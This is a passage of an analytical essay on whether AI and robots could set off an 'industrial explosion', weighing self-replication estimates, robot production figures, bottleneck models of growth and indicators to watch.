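*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, divides the process into three stages. At first AI directs human workers, which the researchers think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines, much like Drexler's assemblers, build almost anything that physics allows. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill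 discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

The last stage is the most speculative. The yearly doubling is based on better data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates it from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The paper applies von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs.

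Suppose that factories, robots and power stations worth $100 produce $100 of new equipment a year, after replacing whatever they wear out or use up. If the owners put all of it to work, capacity doubles in a year. If they consume half, capacity grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months (ln 2/ln 1.5 = 1.71 years), which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that limit because factories can make them.

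RepRap depended on bought motors and chips, but the tables in Binder's calculation include the industries that make them. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive ore would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years.

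But Binder gets a closed loop by assuming that AI can do every job in these industries, and he grants that current systems are not close to that. People still do much of the work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimated that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would require about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

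The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current production. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese suppliers to expand. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so a shortage of parts is a smaller obstacle for robots than it was for RepRap.

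Binder argues that production could grow enormously even if robots always need some human help. If people still have to do one task in 20, they can leave the other 19 to machines, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if people can switch to the remaining tasks. An accountant can't become an electrician without retraining, and if production doubled every year, a 20-fold expansion would leave only a little over four years to retrain most of the workforce.

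Yearly doubling is also an upper limit, as 2ⁿ was for Bowyer's comb-making printers. Owners will keep reinvesting only while they expect someone to buy what the new factories make, or while they fear falling behind a rival. Binder doesn't promise quick abundance. He expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

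### What robots can do outside demonstrations

Humanoid robots are supposed to do almost any job, like Gershenfeld's personal fabricator, which was meant to make almost anything. So far, specialised robots have been much more useful than humanoid ones.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double | Main buyers or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
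| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, including war |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuuming floors |

Denain and Rivière, who made these estimates, write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that the six-month doubling time is probably anomalous. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *As EV sales continue to plummet, Elon Musk says Optimus robots will...* that Tesla had an Optimus serve popcorn at the opening of its Los Angeles diner. This was a demonstration in a place Tesla controls, and serving popcorn is an easy job to arrange for a robot.

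Robots are getting better at more general tasks. Binder mentions systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Waymo's cars, which are also robots, already carry paying passengers on public streets. Developing them took more than 15 years of work on a single task, though newer methods may well make the next task quicker to automate.

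People who expect rapid progress in robotics disagree about what is still missing. Binder thinks robot bodies have been good enough for decades and lack only a capable controller. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that software is no longer the main obstacle and progress now depends on fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. Both could be partly right, but a forecast for four years from now deserves a wide margin of error when two well-informed optimists disagree about what is missing.

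General robots have one clear advantage over the personal fabricator: better software can improve a robot that already exists, but it can't make a plastic printer extrude copper. AI also doesn't require a single machine that does everything, because the same model could run an excavator, a robotic arm and a kitchen, much as a fab lab combined several machines under one roof.

### What would be left in the price

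Robots are already fairly cheap. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace labour costing $30 an hour and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if it did only four hours' worth of human work a day, payback would take about 250 days. So a high price isn't what keeps humanoids out of ordinary workplaces, and a low price wasn't enough to get 3D printers widely adopted either.

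Thinking could become very cheap too. Altman expects its cost to approach that of electricity, and he put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about a two-hundredth of a cent at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. Longer tasks use far more energy, and supplying it requires building power stations. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman explains why energy is the main constraint on making more chips.

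For most goods, thinking is only part of the price. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a house costs $400,000:

| Part of the price | Today | AI and robots do the design and building for free | Materials also become 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Design and building work | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Materials and equipment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
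| Permits, fees and finance | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $280,000 | $190,000 |

Free labour would take 30% off the price of a house. Much cheaper materials, which would require automated mines, mills and power stations, would bring the total reduction to just over half. Most of the remaining price is land. AI can't make more of it, and if incomes rise, people will probably bid more for the best sites. Permits account for little of the price, but the house can't be built if they are refused. Land accounts for almost none of the price of a chair or a bicycle, so those prices could fall much further, and any abundance AI brings will probably be very uneven.

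### How bottlenecks limit output

Suppose a builder needs a design, a permit and a crew for each house. In one month the architects can finish ten designs, the council can approve eight permits and the crews can build six houses, so the builder completes six. If AI produces unlimited designs, the builder still completes six. If robots then double what the crews can build, the builder completes eight, because permits are now the limit.

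Economists call tasks like these complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It is zero for the builder but higher in most of the economy, since a better design can save some building work. Whenever σ is below one, the scarce tasks limit output, however much there is of the others.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this idea to model economic growth. If AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

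(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| All cognitive work, a third of costs | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times as much | 20 times as much | 8,000 times as much |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so they conclude that free and unlimited cognitive work would add less than a fifth to GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites a later article by Jones that also gives a gain of 19%, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with a σ of 0.2. The table shows how much the gain depends on σ, which nobody can measure precisely. It also keeps the other tasks fixed, so it leaves out any way AI might speed them up.

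Some historical evidence supports the low values. Jones (2026) pointed out in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that people now carry over 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year, as it has since the 1870s.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, but the simulation does not predict stagnation. Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, but over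 perhaps 30 years rather than five.

Their evidence on past automation is rough. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

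AI might help invent a better conductor or persuade a council to issue permits faster, which a desktop printer couldn't do. This is the best reason to think that AI's limits will be shorter-lived than the printer's. Amodei expects other factors to hold intelligence back at first, but thinks that intelligence increasingly "routes around" them. For example, it could develop laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. In his 2026 essay he adds that AI companies look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one to fix them. Image generators once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon corrected this flaw, which many people had thought was permanent.

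In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

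Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once robots can do general labour, because human workers will no longer be among the bottlenecks. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in Jones's May talk. The two forecasts differ mainly on when robots will match people, which economic theory can't determine.

The reply is convincing for bottlenecks that consist of missing knowledge or skill. Companies can collect examples of a task that an AI failed, train it on them and try again, and in software they do this within months. Physical tasks take longer because a robot has to try them in the real world, but the method is the same. The reply is much less convincing for land and for rules that people want to keep. Even if an AI showed a council how to approve houses faster, the neighbours could still object. Amodei concedes part of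 this, writing that he is less confident about AI's effect on economic growth than about its ability to invent technologies, because the economy involves so many human constraints.

The two sides are also partly addressing different time periods. Jones and Tonetti have the better argument about the next several years, since even a perfect robot design would still need factories, reducers and trained staff. The reply is stronger over several decades, because few bottlenecks in labour or know-how are likely to last that long if AI keeps improving. Neither argument implies an end to scarcity, since an economy could grow by 20% a year and still ration beachfront houses by price.

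### What to watch

Humanoid robot production is still too small to be a good guide to future growth, just as sales of personal 3D printers were a poor guide until the keenest buyers had bought one. A better test will come when makers approach 500,000 humanoids a year, the most the current supply of reducers allows. If production still doubles every year beyond that point, suppliers will have removed that bottleneck and the customers will no longer be mainly laboratories and marketing departments.

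Repeat orders will be even more informative. A first order may be only for publicity, but a warehouse that tries ten robots and then buys 200 has found them useful. The best measure would be hours of paid work per robot, particularly at businesses with no stake in the robot maker. For households, the equivalent is whether people still use the robot a year later.

The full cost of an hour of acceptable robot work, including repairs, supervision and mistakes, matters more than the robot's purchase price. If that cost falls below local wages for one job after another, general robots are arriving. A fall in the purchase price alone, as happened with desktop printers, would not show this.

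Measuring how much of robot production needs no human labour would test the self-copying argument directly. Hours of human work per robot would be a better measure than a count of parts, which was misleading for RepRap. The hours should include work at the mines and at the suppliers of motors, reducers and chips. Agility, an American robot maker, plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, or one worker for every 20 robots made annually. Automating that factory alone would leave most of the production chain dependent on human labour.

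Prices of physical goods are harder to interpret. If Binder is right, machinery and construction would become more expensive early in an industrial explosion, so a rise in their prices could support his forecast. But tariffs or an ordinary investment boom could also raise these prices, so a rise counts as evidence only if robot output is also growing rapidly. Sustained falls in the prices of furniture, building work and food relative to incomes would come later and be the first direct evidence of abundance.

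Economic growth data may show which forecasts are more accurate sooner than one might expect. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, American growth in 2030 is close to 2% in the slow case and above 6% in the fast one. A single year of high growth could be a rebound from a recession, but three or four years above 5% would be very hard to explain with the slow simulation. Growth near 2% in 2030 would count against the fast simulation and Bayesian Investor's timetable, but not against Binder, who sets no date for AGI.
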